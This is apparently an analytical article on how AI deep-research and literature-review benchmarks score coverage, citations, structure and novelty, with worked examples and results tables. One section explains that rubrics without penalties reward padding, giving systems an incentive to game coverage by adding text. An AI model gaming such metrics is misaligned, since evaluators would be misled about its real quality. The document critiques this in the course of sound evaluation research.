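The final score is the average over every role that appears in either section. For example, the human author might use six citations for background, three for contrast and one for a method that the paper extends. A system with eight background citations, two contrasts and no extension gets 0.86, 0.80 and 0, for an average of 0.55. A system that uses all ten of its citations as background gets 0.75, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.25. The lower score is a sensible penalty for summarizing earlier work instead of positioning the paper in relation to it.

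Other consequences of the formula are harder to defend. A role that appears once counts as much as one that appears six times. A section with the right mix of roles but twice as many citations scores only 0.67. The formula also ignores which paper has which role. A system could draw a contrast with the method that the paper extends, claim to extend the method that the paper rejects, and still get a perfect 1.00.

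### A high writing score without sources

RWGBench also scores writing. GPT-5.5 marks each section from 1 to 5 on how ready it is for publication, and the program rescales the mark to between 0 and 1. The prompt's criteria are coherence, organisation, fluency and academic style, and they exclude the correctness and coverage of citations.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 when it wrote without any search results, compared with 0.525 for the human authors (about 3.9 and 3.1 on the original scale). One section it wrote this way, for a paper on communication between language-model agents, received full marks although none of its citation markers referred to a supplied paper.

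To check whether GPT-5.5 favours its own prose, Xie and colleagues had Claude Opus and Gemini Pro mark a sample of 265 sections. Leaving out pairs of sections that either judge in a comparison scored equally, Claude Opus agreed with GPT-5.5's ordering 95.3% of the time and Gemini Pro 93.4%. This makes a bias specific to GPT-5.5 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a preference that all three models share. Agreement with people was lower. In the human study, the writing score matched the majority preference in 11 of 17 decisive comparisons, though it did so in all five where the annotators strongly agreed.

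Having to use sources can lower the score considerably. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.600 without sources, 0.163 when it had to cite papers from dense retrieval, and 0.270 when it had the same prompt but the human authors' own references. A writer who must fit 25 real papers into 687 words will probably write more densely than one who doesn't have to cite real papers. Human authors also face page limits.

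The writing score may be a fair measure of polish, but it can't show that GPT-5.5 writes better related-work sections than researchers do. The judge is told to ignore citations, so a section can score well even if its citations don't lead to any source.

### When the system already has the right papers

A poor section may result from poor search or from poor use of what the search found. Oracle retrieval separates these causes by giving the system papers that the human authors cited. Patel and colleagues gave DeepScholar-ref the authors' important references, either only those on arXiv or all of them, and compared the results with those from the three search services:

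| Source of papers | Organisation (GPT-4.1, Claude) | Nuggets (GPT-4.1, Claude) | Organisation (Llama 4) | Nuggets (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv search | 0.698 | 0.307 | 0.206 | 0.241 |
| Parallel | 0.865 | 0.444 | 0.246 | 0.265 |
| Tavily | 0.929 | 0.327 | 0.111 | 0.229 |
| Oracle, arXiv references | 0.782 | 0.487 | 0.202 | 0.316 |
| Oracle, all important references | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.198 | 0.350 |

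With the stronger models, perfect retrieval raised nugget coverage from 0.307 to 0.528 at most. That closes about a third of the gap to the human-written section, but nearly half of the nuggets were still missing. Even with the same references, coverage depended on the models. The version with GPT-4.1 and Claude covered 0.528 of the nuggets, and the version with Llama 4 covered 0.350.

Poor synthesis doesn't explain all of the remaining gap, because some nuggets may come from references that the judge considered unimportant and the oracle therefore left out. The starting figure is also slightly doubtful, because DeepScholar-ref with Claude and the Claude search agent have identical scores on both organisation and nuggets, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Other versions of DeepScholar-ref with strong models started between 0.331 and 0.384, so the true gain might be smaller.

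Parallel gave the stronger models more than 60% of the oracle's improvement in nuggets, although it found only 16% of the important references. Tavily found 7% but led to the best organised sections. Organisation seems almost unrelated to whether a system finds those references.

RWGBench has a similar experiment. These are GPT-5.5's results with an ordinary prompt, and with a "target-aware" prompt that asks the model to relate the supplied papers to the new one:

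| Papers supplied | Prompt | Recall | Structure similarity | Citation-frame alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct request | 0.000 | 0.603 | 0.064 |
| Dense retrieval | Ordinary | 0.175 | 0.605 | 0.363 |
| Human authors' references | Ordinary | 0.971 | 0.609 | 0.354 |
| Dense retrieval | Target-aware | 0.091 | 0.632 | 0.437 |
| Human authors' references | Target-aware | 0.652 | 0.625 | 0.479 |

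When GPT-5.5 was given the authors' references, it cited nearly all of them, but the structure and framing of its related-work section hardly changed. Xie and colleagues conclude that placing and framing citations is a separate problem from choosing them. The results fit that conclusion, and the prompt affected framing more than the papers did. But structure similarity is about the same with the right papers, the wrong papers or no papers, so it may be a poor measure of improvement.

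The comparison with people is weaker than it appears. Human-written sections score 1.000 on structure and framing because the program compares each section with itself. The human score for topical relevance also looks wrong. This score is the average similarity between the new paper's abstract and those of the papers it cites, so it depends only on which papers a section cites. GPT-5.5 cited 97% of the references in the human-written sections and nothing else, so its score should nearly equal the human one, yet it scored 0.782 and the human-written sections scored 0.902. Xie and colleagues apparently calculated the human score in some other way, which is a reason to be cautious about the human claim-support score of 0.866.

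*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs an oracle test on whole survey papers, giving models the bibliography of a published survey and checking their reports against about 200 points from the original. A correct point earns 1, an omission 0 and an error −1. A group of related points earns full marks once the report has covered most of them. Qwen3-235B had the best score across all 96 tasks, 35.5%, when it planned the survey, read selected papers in full and wrote one part at a time. It scored 24.8% when it wrote everything in a single pass.

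The models mostly left things out rather than getting them wrong. With the planned approach, at least 90% of the points each model mentioned were correct. In the single-pass test, however, the models saw only a summary of each paper, so some of the missing details may not have been in the summaries.

Expert readers provide more direct evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a published review of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They gave all 102 articles to Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code running Opus 5. Each tool wrote a critical synthesis on ten themes. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which text, scored each theme from 1 to 5. Expert A had led the published review, and expert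 B studies severe storms but had no part in the review.

| Tool | Accuracy (A, B) | Insight (A, B) | Articles cited | Cited from the 18 that discuss the plume in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.4, 2.3 | 41 | 16 |
| Codex | 3.7, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.4 | 27 | 13 |
| Claude Code | 4.3, 3.6 | 4.2, 2.5 | 79 | 18 |

Both experts rated every text higher for accuracy than for insight. Expert B called the texts "just a summary without any insights". None of the tools mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air arriving from Africa, which is central to the dispute over where the plume originates. All three also overstated how much the literature agrees, although the prompt warned against claiming a consensus without evidence.

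Claude Code cited all 18 of the most important articles, but only by citing more than three-quarters of the collection, so this is weak evidence that it can pick out the important ones. In a separate test, the tools had to say which articles discussed the plume in depth and which only mentioned it. They classed all 18 as in-depth, but did the same for between 40% and 79% of the articles that only mentioned the plume.

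The two experts disagreed about Claude Code's text, the best of the three. Expert A gave it 4.2 for insight, while expert B gave it 2.5, about the same as the other two. Both experts co-authored the study. Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their own prompt for the dull results, because it had many rules against unsupported statements and nothing that encouraged interpretation. A prompt that encouraged interpretation might have produced more insight, but perhaps with less accuracy.

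### Judging a draft by an expert's preferences

Şahinuç and colleagues hold that several related-work sections can be valid for the same paper. They separate requirements that any section must meet from preferences that vary between authors. Their evaluation system, GREP, uses 50 papers in language processing and computer vision. The generating model receives the title, abstract and introduction of the main paper and of each paper it should cite, so this test doesn't involve search either.

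| Criterion | Kind | What a draft must do |
|---|---|---|
| Citation verification | Requirement | Cite every supplied paper and invent none |
| Faithfulness | Requirement | Make no claim about a cited paper that the supplied text fails to support |
| Positioning | Requirement | State how the main paper differs from earlier work |
| Length | Preference | Come within 25% of the author's length |
| Citation emphasis | Preference | Give each cited paper a share of the text within 25% of the author's |
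| Positioning type and ratio | Preference | State the paper's contribution in each paragraph or at the end, as the author did |

GREP gives the model feedback after each draft, and the model revises, for five drafts in all. To make the LLM judges more reliable, Şahinuç and colleagues ask them one narrow question at a time and include worked examples of a pass and a fail.

They tested the judges with 16 senior doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, ten in language processing and six in computer vision. Each expert compared drafts from two models, gave feedback and compared the revised drafts. The experts worked without the original author's section and followed their own preferences. With OpenAI models as judges, GREP agreed with the experts about which draft positioned the paper better in 75% of comparisons in language processing and 72% in vision. The best of three general-purpose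 judges agreed in 63% and 50%, respectively.

The experts made only 50 comparisons per criterion, so these percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 58% to 87% for language processing and 49% to 87% for vision. GREP probably does better than chance, but its lead over the other judges could be partly luck.

Every model passed GREP's positioning requirement, while citation-frame scores in RWGBench were low, probably because GREP's requirement is much easier to meet. A sentence such as "unlike previous work, we address efficiency" is enough to pass, even if one of the cited methods is also efficient. Models have evidently learned to include such a sentence, but passing does not show that they have identified the important difference from previous work.

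Faithfulness was the hardest requirement. The best model, o3-mini, produced a first draft with no unsupported citations for only 20% of the papers. Because one error fails the whole draft, this rate understates the model's accuracy on individual citations. With an average of 13.5 cited papers, a model that was right about each one 89% of the time would have about 20% of its drafts pass if its errors were independent. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly rejected 10% of sound citations, even a perfect draft would pass only about 24% of the time.

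Feedback helped less than one might expect. Models often fixed one problem and introduced another. When Şahinuç and colleagues changed the preferred style of positioning at the third draft, scores for that criterion dropped, and two more rounds of feedback did not fully restore them.

### Whether one author's structure is a fair standard

An author can organise the same literature in several good ways. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a survey of tests for language models, which could group the tests by the ability they measure, such as mathematics or coding, or by format, such as multiple choice. A score based on similarity to the author's text would penalise the arrangement the author didn't choose.

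Xie and colleagues reply that structure similarity and citation-frame alignment are relative diagnostics, used to compare systems, and that they do not treat the author's structure as the only correct one. The comparison works if the unfair penalties fall about equally on every system, because averaging over 100 papers should then preserve the ranking. It fails if one system habitually uses a good structure that few authors choose, because that system would lose marks repeatedly.

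The reply also limits what we can conclude from the scores. Xie and colleagues write that even the better GPT-5.5 results are far below the human reference, but a relative diagnostic gives no reason to expect a good section to score near 1.000. Their human study modestly supports using the scores to compare sections. Structure similarity matched the annotators' view of which section positioned the paper better in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the annotators strongly agreed, excluding sections written without sources.

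Zhang and colleagues avoid the objection by telling the system which structure to use, for example which three categories to sort the methods into. This makes comparisons fair because every report has the same task. But choosing the categories is a large part of synthesis, and the test no longer measures it. Even with the structure prescribed, GPT-5.2 scored only 36.1% on these instructions in a single pass and 26.2% with the planned approach, partly because its final edit often failed to reproduce the full text. Some points are also awarded for facts, such as the entries in a required table, so a low score may reflect missing information as well as poor organisation.

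GREP treats the author's choices as preferences that the system should follow on request. That suits a researcher who already knows what the section should look like and wants help writing it. The pairwise comparison in DeepScholar-Bench is closer to what someone needs if they want the system to propose a structure, because it accepts any arrangement that is easy to follow. A second expert's score would be a more realistic target than 1.000 for structure similarity, as it would be for recall, but RWGBench has only one human-written section per paper.

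## Whether an answer covers what experts expect

Open research questions usually have no human-written section to compare a report with, so most benchmarks that use them grade against a rubric. Coverage is the share of the rubric's points that the report makes. This score therefore depends on who chose the points and how hard they are to satisfy, as well as on the report.

### Weighted coverage in ResearcherBench

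Xu and colleagues calculate a coverage score for each question:

coverage = Σ(*wᵢ* × *cᵢ*) ÷ Σ*wᵢ*

The weight of point *i* is *wᵢ*, and *cᵢ* is the judge's verdict on it, 1 or 0. Here is an invented rubric for the question of whether engineers could redesign the transformer to handle video and audio as efficiently as text:

| Point | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why video costs more to process than text | 3 | 1 | 0 |
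| Compares designs that would lower the cost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Discusses how to keep sound and picture aligned | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions possible applications | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each report makes three of the four points. Report A scores 6/8, or 0.75, while report B scores 5/8, or 0.63, because it misses the most important point.

The judge's instructions allow no partial credit, so a report that only touches on a point gets 0 for it. The citation check in the same benchmark accepts partial support. A report gets credit for a rubric point whether or not it cites a source for it, and mistakes elsewhere in the report don't lower its rubric score.

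Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted the insights for these rubrics, listing 8 to 15 for each question. Experts checked the lists and added what the model had missed. Annotators with advanced degrees or professional experience in AI then turned the insights into weighted points, and the team revised points that worked badly on sample reports.

Xu and colleagues also argue that language models cannot reliably generate such criteria "directly". Their own procedure is barely consistent with that view. People decided what to grade and how much it mattered, but the model made the first selection, and the annotators' instructions described the task as turning its insights into a rubric. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, warn that people who only review a model's rubric may anchor on it. The ResearcherBench annotators did more than review, and they could consult the original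 discussion, which should have limited anchoring. Xu and colleagues did not compare their rubrics with ones that experts wrote without the model, so we don't know how much the model's selection affected them.

On reports from March and April 2025, OpenAI Deep Research scored 0.703 and Gemini Deep Research 0.693. Next came Perplexity Deep Research at 0.480, Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro at 0.466, Grok 3 DeepSearch at 0.441, Grok 3 DeeperSearch at 0.440 and GPT-4o Search Preview at 0.358. With 65 questions, a difference of 0.01 is too small to show whether OpenAI or Gemini is better, but chance is very unlikely to explain their lead of more than 0.21 over the other five systems.

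### Why consulting questions scored highest

Xu and colleagues report that every system did best on open consulting questions, where the top systems covered more than 76% of the weighted points. If OpenAI scored at least 76% on these 33 questions, it averaged at most about 64% on the 32 technical and literature questions, which is at least roughly 12 points lower.

Xu and colleagues conclude that deep-research systems are better suited to helping develop ideas than to giving precise technical guidance. A simpler explanation is that the consulting rubrics are easier to satisfy. Claude was instructed to look for exact specifications, mathematical formulations and edge cases in technical questions, and for key papers and major research groups in literature reviews. For consulting questions, the list included future trends, multiple perspectives and societal implications. An answer can cover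 societal implications in many ways, but it can satisfy a point about a particular measurement only by giving that measurement.

The rubrics may differ less than the instructions suggest, which would weaken this explanation. The annotators had to make every point specific enough to pass or fail, whatever the type of question, and the consulting list also included novel hypotheses, which are hard to match. All the systems showed the same pattern, but this could be because they share a strength or because easy rubrics helped them equally. A better test would be to have experts answer the questions without seeing the rubrics. If they also scored about 12 points higher on consulting questions, the rubrics would probably be responsible.

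Even if the consulting rubrics are just as hard, coverage is weak evidence that a system is good at generating ideas. The rubrics list points that somebody had already thought of, so a system would get no credit for an excellent new idea. High coverage does show that a system can raise the considerations an expert would raise, which is useful in a consultation.

### Who should write the rubric

ResearchRubrics relies on people more than the other benchmarks do. It has 101 prompts on subjects including AI, history and consumer advice, with 2,593 criteria, none suggested by a language model. For each prompt, one person drafted the rubric, a second revised it with the first, and a third gave it a final review. The project took more than 2,800 hours. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong scientific or technical background who is skilled at designing tasks. The writers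 chose subjects they were familiar with, but they were not necessarily specialists in them.

ResearchRubrics weights its criteria from −5 to 5, so a report can lose marks for errors or irrelevant material. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, meaning that an answer without them is fundamentally flawed. A fully satisfied criterion earns its whole weight and a partly satisfied one earns half. The final score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights. In 2025, Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI Deep Research 66.4% and Perplexity Deep Research 56.6%. Without partial credit, they scored 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%.

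Sharma and colleagues find that two kinds of criteria account for 45% to 50% of failures: requirements the prompt implies but doesn't state, and synthesis of information from several sources. They conclude that systems are particularly weak in these areas. But their "failure rate" is a category's share of all failed criteria, not the chance of failing a criterion in that category. Implied requirements are one of the two largest categories in the rubrics, so they would account for many failures even if systems met them as often as other criteria.

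In DRACO, specialists drafted the rubrics in at least six exchanges with a language model. About 45% of the tasks were then sent back for revision because Perplexity's own system scored above 90% on the first version. *DRACO* reports overall scores from early 2026 of 70.5% for Perplexity Deep Research with Opus 4.6, 59.0% for Gemini Deep Research and 52.1% for OpenAI Deep Research with o3. These scores don't measure in absolute terms how fully a system meets experts' expectations, because the difficulty was adjusted to keep Perplexity's system from scoring too high. They also measure more than coverage, since only about a fifth of the criteria concern breadth and depth of analysis.

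In ScholarQA-CS2's pooled rubrics, critical points count twice as much as valuable ones. Because such a rubric might favour the ten systems whose answers supplied its points, Bragg and colleagues built versions that each left out one system's answers. With a pool of four systems, leaving out a system's own answers lowered its score by 5 points on average. The effect shrank as the pool grew, but a system released after the rubric was made may still be at a small disadvantage because its answers could not be in the pool.

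Hwang and colleagues asked five experts to rank three kinds of rubric for the same questions, which gave each kind 50 pairwise matches. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their matches. Rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge, using DeepResearch Bench's method, won 40%, and OpenScholar's human-written rubrics won 28%.

This is evidence against the assumption that human rubrics are always better, but the test favoured pooled rubrics in some ways. Two of the three ranking criteria were how much important content a rubric covered and how comprehensively it did so, which suits a list compiled from ten answers. The experts had also just read three systems' reports, so points typical of such reports may have seemed more necessary than they were. Pooling points from several experts, instead of two annotators, might have worked better than either kind of rubric. ScholarIdeas, which draws its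 rubrics from peer reviews, is the closest of these benchmarks to that approach.

By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase their human-written criteria, agreement between LLM judges and people fell by about 15 to 20 points. Rewording criteria can therefore change what a judge looks for, but this result doesn't show that a model would write poor criteria from scratch, since people had presumably graded the reports against the original wording.

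Rubrics can also come from published surveys. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which has 21,400 questions in 75 fields and takes many of its rubric points from survey papers. This method requires little new work from experts, but the rubrics average only about 7.5 points each, and some of those points come from a model's own knowledge.

### Criteria adapted to each task

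DeepResearch Bench grades content with RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation). RACE scores every answer on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and only the judge-written criteria within these four dimensions change from task to task. A market forecast and a medical review can therefore have different criteria for insight. *DR Tulu* (2025), a study of training deep-research models with rubrics, reports the overall result as a plain average of the four scores.

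RACE scores how well a report meets each criterion, so it can distinguish a thorough discussion of a point from a brief mention. ResearcherBench can't, because it gives either one the full weight of the point or nothing. RACE's drawback is that its criteria are set without human judgment about what the answer should contain. Xu and colleagues accept such criteria for general reports but not for frontier research, and Sharma and colleagues object that comparing systems with a model-written reference is circular.

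RACE scores are also easy to misread because 50 means parity with the reference report. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists comprehensiveness scores from DeepResearch Bench of 48.5 for Gemini Deep Research, 46.9 for OpenAI Deep Research and 40.7 for Perplexity Deep Research. Sharma and colleagues take scores below 50 as a sign that systems have fundamental limitations, but OpenAI's 46.9 corresponds to roughly 88% of the reference's marks, and Perplexity's 40.7 to roughly 69%. These percentages don't measure how close the reference itself came to what an expert would want.

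### Why coverage rewards length

If a rubric has no negative points, adding text to a report can raise its coverage score but can't lower it, so a system that is unsure what the reader wants has an incentive to include everything that might be relevant. ScholarQA-CS2 counters this by measuring answer relevance, the share of a report's paragraphs that directly address the question. Hwang and colleagues say that deep-research systems stray off topic more often than they invent things.

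Suppose a 20-paragraph report stays on topic and covers 7 of 10 equally weighted points. Adding 20 paragraphs, two that each make a missing point and 18 that are off topic, raises coverage from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowers answer relevance from 1.00 to 0.55 (22 of 40 paragraphs). Coverage and relevance each make up a quarter of the final score, so the longer report loses about 6 points out of 100 if its citation scores stay the same. If coverage were the only measure, it would gain 20 points.

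Answer relevance doesn't penalise every kind of padding. A paragraph that repeats an earlier one still counts as relevant because it addresses the question. Because the metric scores whole paragraphs, it could also miss digressions inside long paragraphs that are mostly on topic.

Length has a fairly weak relationship with rubric scores. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Gemini and OpenAI, so length accounts for only 6% to 8% of the variation in each system's scores. Some of this relationship is legitimate, since a report needs space to make more points. *LiveResearchBench* also finds that longer reports are not consistently better, and notes that some of the length comes from long web addresses.

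### Checklists drawn from the request

LiveResearchBench defines coverage more narrowly. GPT-5 breaks each request into a checklist, and human experts verify the items. One request is about the size and growth of the US market for enterprise AI services in 2024 and 2025. Its checklist has nine items, including whether the report gives the market size for both years and whether it focuses on the United States.

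A checklist drawn from the user's request sets an unusually clear standard, because everything the system has to provide is in the request. But a wrong figure would satisfy an item such as "Does the report provide the market size?" The checklist also omits anything important that the user didn't know to ask for, which is often the reason for consulting an expert.

In the 2025 tests, Grok-4 Heavy Deep Research had the highest coverage at 89.3%, followed by OpenAI's o3 Deep Research at 85.0%, GPT-5 with search at 83.4%, Gemini Deep Research at 75.8% and Perplexity Sonar Deep Research at 65.5%. GPT-5's own score should be treated with some caution, because GPT-5 wrote the first version of the checklists and was one of the two judges. However, the two open-source systems that used GPT-5 scored only 65.3% and 61.6%, so the judge can't have favoured everything GPT-5 wrote.

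LiveResearchBench scores depth of analysis separately from coverage, and a system can do well on coverage without doing well on depth. Two LLM judges compare each report with one from Open Deep Research, an open-source system, on qualities such as causal reasoning, criticism and use of evidence. Grok-4 Heavy led on coverage but barely beat this baseline on depth. Deerflow+, which had the 61.6% coverage score, also beat it.

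### Coverage measured on a tree

DRBench Pro uses rubric points to measure both breadth and depth. Huang, Yan and colleagues start from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploring video games. Claude Opus 4.8 then builds a tree of related articles up to three links away. For each question, it takes ten main branches, called research directions, and writes a request about their broader themes. It also writes one rubric point for every link, such as that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name. The 144 questions have 44,102 points, about 306 each.

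A flat checklist would score the share of these points that a report covers. But about 80% of them are three links from the starting article, so the result would mostly reflect minor details. DRBench Pro uses each point's position in the tree instead:

breadth at a link = 0.6*x* + 0.4 × the average breadth of the links below it

depth at a link = 0.25*x* + 0.75*d* × (1 if *x* = 1, or 0.75 if *x* = 0)

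*x* is 1 if the report covers the link and 0 if it doesn't. At the end of a chain, breadth and depth both equal *x*. Elsewhere, depth is a weighted average of the depths below, starting with the best chain and giving each further chain half the weight of the one before. The report's breadth is the plain average over the main branches, and its depth is an average over the same branches with the halving weights. Overall coverage is the square root of breadth times depth.

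Two real chains from the roguelike tree show the difference. One runs from *Rogue* to permanent death, then to "save scumming", or restoring saved files to avoid permanent death. The other runs from an earlier game, *Beneath Apple Manor*, to procedural generation, then to the random seeds behind it. Suppose the rubric contained only these six points. Report A covers the entire *Rogue* chain and nothing else, while report B covers *Rogue*, permanent death and *Beneath Apple Manor*.

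| Report | Flat coverage | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Similar differences occur in real reports. On a question about the British entertainment mogul Lew Grade, Perplexity Sonar Deep Research scored 27.3% for breadth and 55.2% for depth, while Grok 4.5 scored 54.5% and 29.8%. Their overall scores were nearly equal, at 38.8% and 40.3%.

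To test whether the tree improves on a flat checklist, Huang, Yan and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports, written by six systems on 12 questions. The experts marked each report from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. For each question, the researchers compared the experts' ranking of the six reports with each score's ranking, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.751 for the tree-based overall score and 0.508 for flat coverage. Ignoring ties, the tree-based score put about 88% of pairs of reports in the experts' order, compared with 75% for flat coverage.

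The tree is clearly better here, but much of the improvement doesn't require its more elaborate rules. Giving each of the three levels equal weight raised the correlation to 0.615, over two-fifths of the gain. Flat coverage does badly partly because this rubric has so many distant details. The result is therefore weaker evidence against ResearcherBench, where people chose a small number of points and gave the minor ones less weight.

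These are some of the scores from 2026:

| System | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with search | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 with search | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% | 1,732 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Wikipedia only | 47.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% | 4,447 |
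| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% | 8,987 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with search | 45.5% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 1,523 |
| Qwen3.8 Max with web search | 36.5% | 31.1% | 44.1% | 3,091 |

The rubric for a history of roguelikes includes save scumming because Wikipedia links the two subjects, not because an expert decided it must be mentioned. Claude Opus 5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it left out 43% of what an expert would expect. Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher when it could search only Wikipedia than when it searched the web. Searching the rubric's source probably helped, although the two set-ups also used different research procedures.

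The scores also depend on which model builds the benchmark. When Huang, Yan and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 fell from 56.8% to 40.2% and Grok 4.5 from 51.3% to 37.6%. Opus 5 still led, but by about half as much. With only ten cases, the narrower lead could be chance, but the large drop in every score shows that the percentages mean little in absolute terms.

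Systems often score low on coverage because they leave out material they found. In 24 cases with seven models, 47% of the points fully covered in the retrieved material were not fully covered in the final report. Some of these omissions were probably good editing, but DRBench Pro has no equivalent of answer relevance, so it gives no credit for leaving out a distracting detail.

Huang, Yan and colleagues also asked the seven models to aim for 1,200 words on the same number of cases. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 17 points to 11, which suggests that differences in length explain perhaps a third of the original gap. Qwen3.8 Max lost nearly 6 points when its reports went from about 2,250 words to 1,200. But Qwen3.7 Plus lost 2 points even though its reports grew by about 300 words.

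## Whether a research idea is sound and adds something new

Reviewing a research idea often means judging an experiment that nobody has run, so the reviewer has to argue from similar work. Moussa and colleagues built ScholarEval to do this, and it reviews each idea once for soundness and once for contribution.

ScholarEval judges soundness by whether similar uses of each proposed method have succeeded or failed in the literature. It judges contribution on dimensions that vary with the idea, such as its method, data, evaluation or conceptual framework.

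A sound plan can start from a false hypothesis, because a good experiment may show that the hypothesis is wrong. A sound plan can also be infeasible. For example, a method with an excellent record may need a brain scanner that the team doesn't have.

ScholarEval judges contribution separately for each dimension of an idea, such as its method or data, rather than labeling the whole idea "novel" or "not novel". A plan to apply an old method to a new kind of data can therefore be weak on method and strong on data. Contribution is also supposed to cover significance, but ScholarEval hardly measures that. It compares ideas with earlier papers only on novelty, and under its final instructions, a lack of novelty counts as a lack of impact.

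### How ScholarEval reviews an idea

The soundness review has five steps:

1. A language model lists the methods in the plan, with the most important first.
2. For each method, the model writes one search query of up to 70 words. Semantic Scholar compares it with 285.6 million passages from papers and returns up to 20.
3. A program collects the papers that those passages cite, downloads the ones it can get free of charge, and extracts each paper's abstract, methods and results.
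4. The model discards papers that have no bearing on the method and summarises what the others did and found.
5. From these summaries, the model writes up the evidence that supports the method, the evidence that contradicts it, and suggestions for improving it.

The third step makes one search go a long way, because a passage about a method often cites several earlier studies that used it.

The contribution review needs a broader search but reads less of each paper:

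1. The model chooses the dimensions that fit the idea and states what the idea would add on each.
2. For each such statement, it writes up to three short queries, which return up to 20 papers each. It scores every abstract from 0 to 5 for similarity to the idea and keeps those with at least 3.
3. For each paper kept, the program adds up to eight that Semantic Scholar recommends as similar and up to ten from the bibliography.
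4. After further filtering, up to 25 papers remain. The model compares each abstract with the idea along every dimension and outputs 1 if the idea is more novel, −1 if the paper is more novel or already contains much the same thing, and 0 if neither is ahead.
5. The model writes strengths, weaknesses and suggestions for each dimension.

Using abstracts keeps the cost down, but an abstract may omit a technique described in the body of the paper, and the review would then overstate the idea's novelty. With Claude 4 Sonnet as its language model, ScholarEval took about 12 minutes and $3.38 per idea, compared with about 3 minutes and $0.49 for OpenAI Deep Research.

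### A braille study as an example

One ScholarIdeas plan comes from Haupt and colleagues' *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations*, which asks how the brains of blind readers turn touch into letters. The researchers record brain activity while participants read braille with either hand, then train a program to identify the letters from the recordings. If a program trained on one hand also works on the other, the activity must represent the letter itself, not just the feeling on one fingertip. To isolate the part that depends on the hand, the plan takes the program's accuracy when trained and tested on the same hand and subtracts its accuracy when tested on the other hand.

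ScholarEval's soundness review listed several earlier studies as support for this subtraction, including one from 2004 that it described as using "the exact same methodology" with blind participants. Under contradictions, it said that the two kinds of representation may not simply add up, and that subtracting one noisy accuracy from another increases the noise. It suggested checking the result with other forms of analysis and adding control patterns that are not letters.

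One dimension of the contribution review was the experimental design. The review praised using the two hands to separate touch from letters, calling the approach "entirely absent from existing braille research". Its main criticism was that others had already studied how the visual cortex processes touch in blind people. It suggested adding sighted participants who would do a similar task by eye.

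The two reviews contradict each other. If the 2004 study used the same method with blind braille readers, the approach has already been used in braille research. ScholarEval writes the reviews separately, and none of its steps compares them.

The soundness review also cites a 2008 study for accuracies of 65% to 72% within a hand and 55% to 62% across hands. This is apparently *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, by Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues, but its abstract describes a different kind of experiment. Sighted adults wore blindfolds for five days while training their sense of touch, and then got better at telling braille characters apart. It would be worth checking the full paper for the percentages before relying on them.

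None of ScholarEval's links failed an automatic check, but that check would not catch an error of this kind. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the test in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*

### How Moussa and colleagues built ScholarIdeas

To find out whether reviews like these are any good, Moussa and colleagues needed research plans that experts had already criticised. They hand-picked 130 papers from ICLR 2025 and eLife. Each had at least two reviewers who broadly agreed, and some criticism of the idea itself, not just the results. They used the first submitted version and the first-round reviews because later versions might already have fixed the problems.

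Claude 4 Sonnet extracted the plans and the rubric points. It merged remarks that several reviewers had made and gave each point three labels: strength or weakness, soundness or contribution, and major or minor.

The six experts who checked this work edited 13.4% of the plans and 79.1% of the review rubrics, often because Claude had mislabelled a point's severity or left in a remark about the results. The high edit rate shows that the human check was necessary. But only one of the six was a computer scientist, so the check was limited for the AI ideas, which account for 425 of the 1,076 rubric points.

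The final set has 117 ideas: 40 in AI, 33 in neuroscience, 24 in biochemistry and 20 in ecology. The rubrics are detailed by the standard of ordinary peer review, with about nine points per idea.

### Coverage of the reviewers' points

A grading program called Prometheus-Eval, running on GPT-4, compares each review with one rubric point at a time and gives a score from 1 to 5. For example, if the point is that a study of visual attention lacks a neutral condition, a review that never mentions this scores 1, one that raises a related matter but misses the core meaning scores 2, one that makes part of the point scores 3, and one that clearly makes the whole point scores 5. Coverage is the average score over all 1,076 points.

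The scale starts at 1, so a blank page would score 1.00. The table's last column shows how far each system got from 1 towards 5. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier, and "OpenAI Deep Research" is the cheaper version that uses o4-mini.

| System | Coverage | Share of the distance from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarEval (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 2.77 | 44% |
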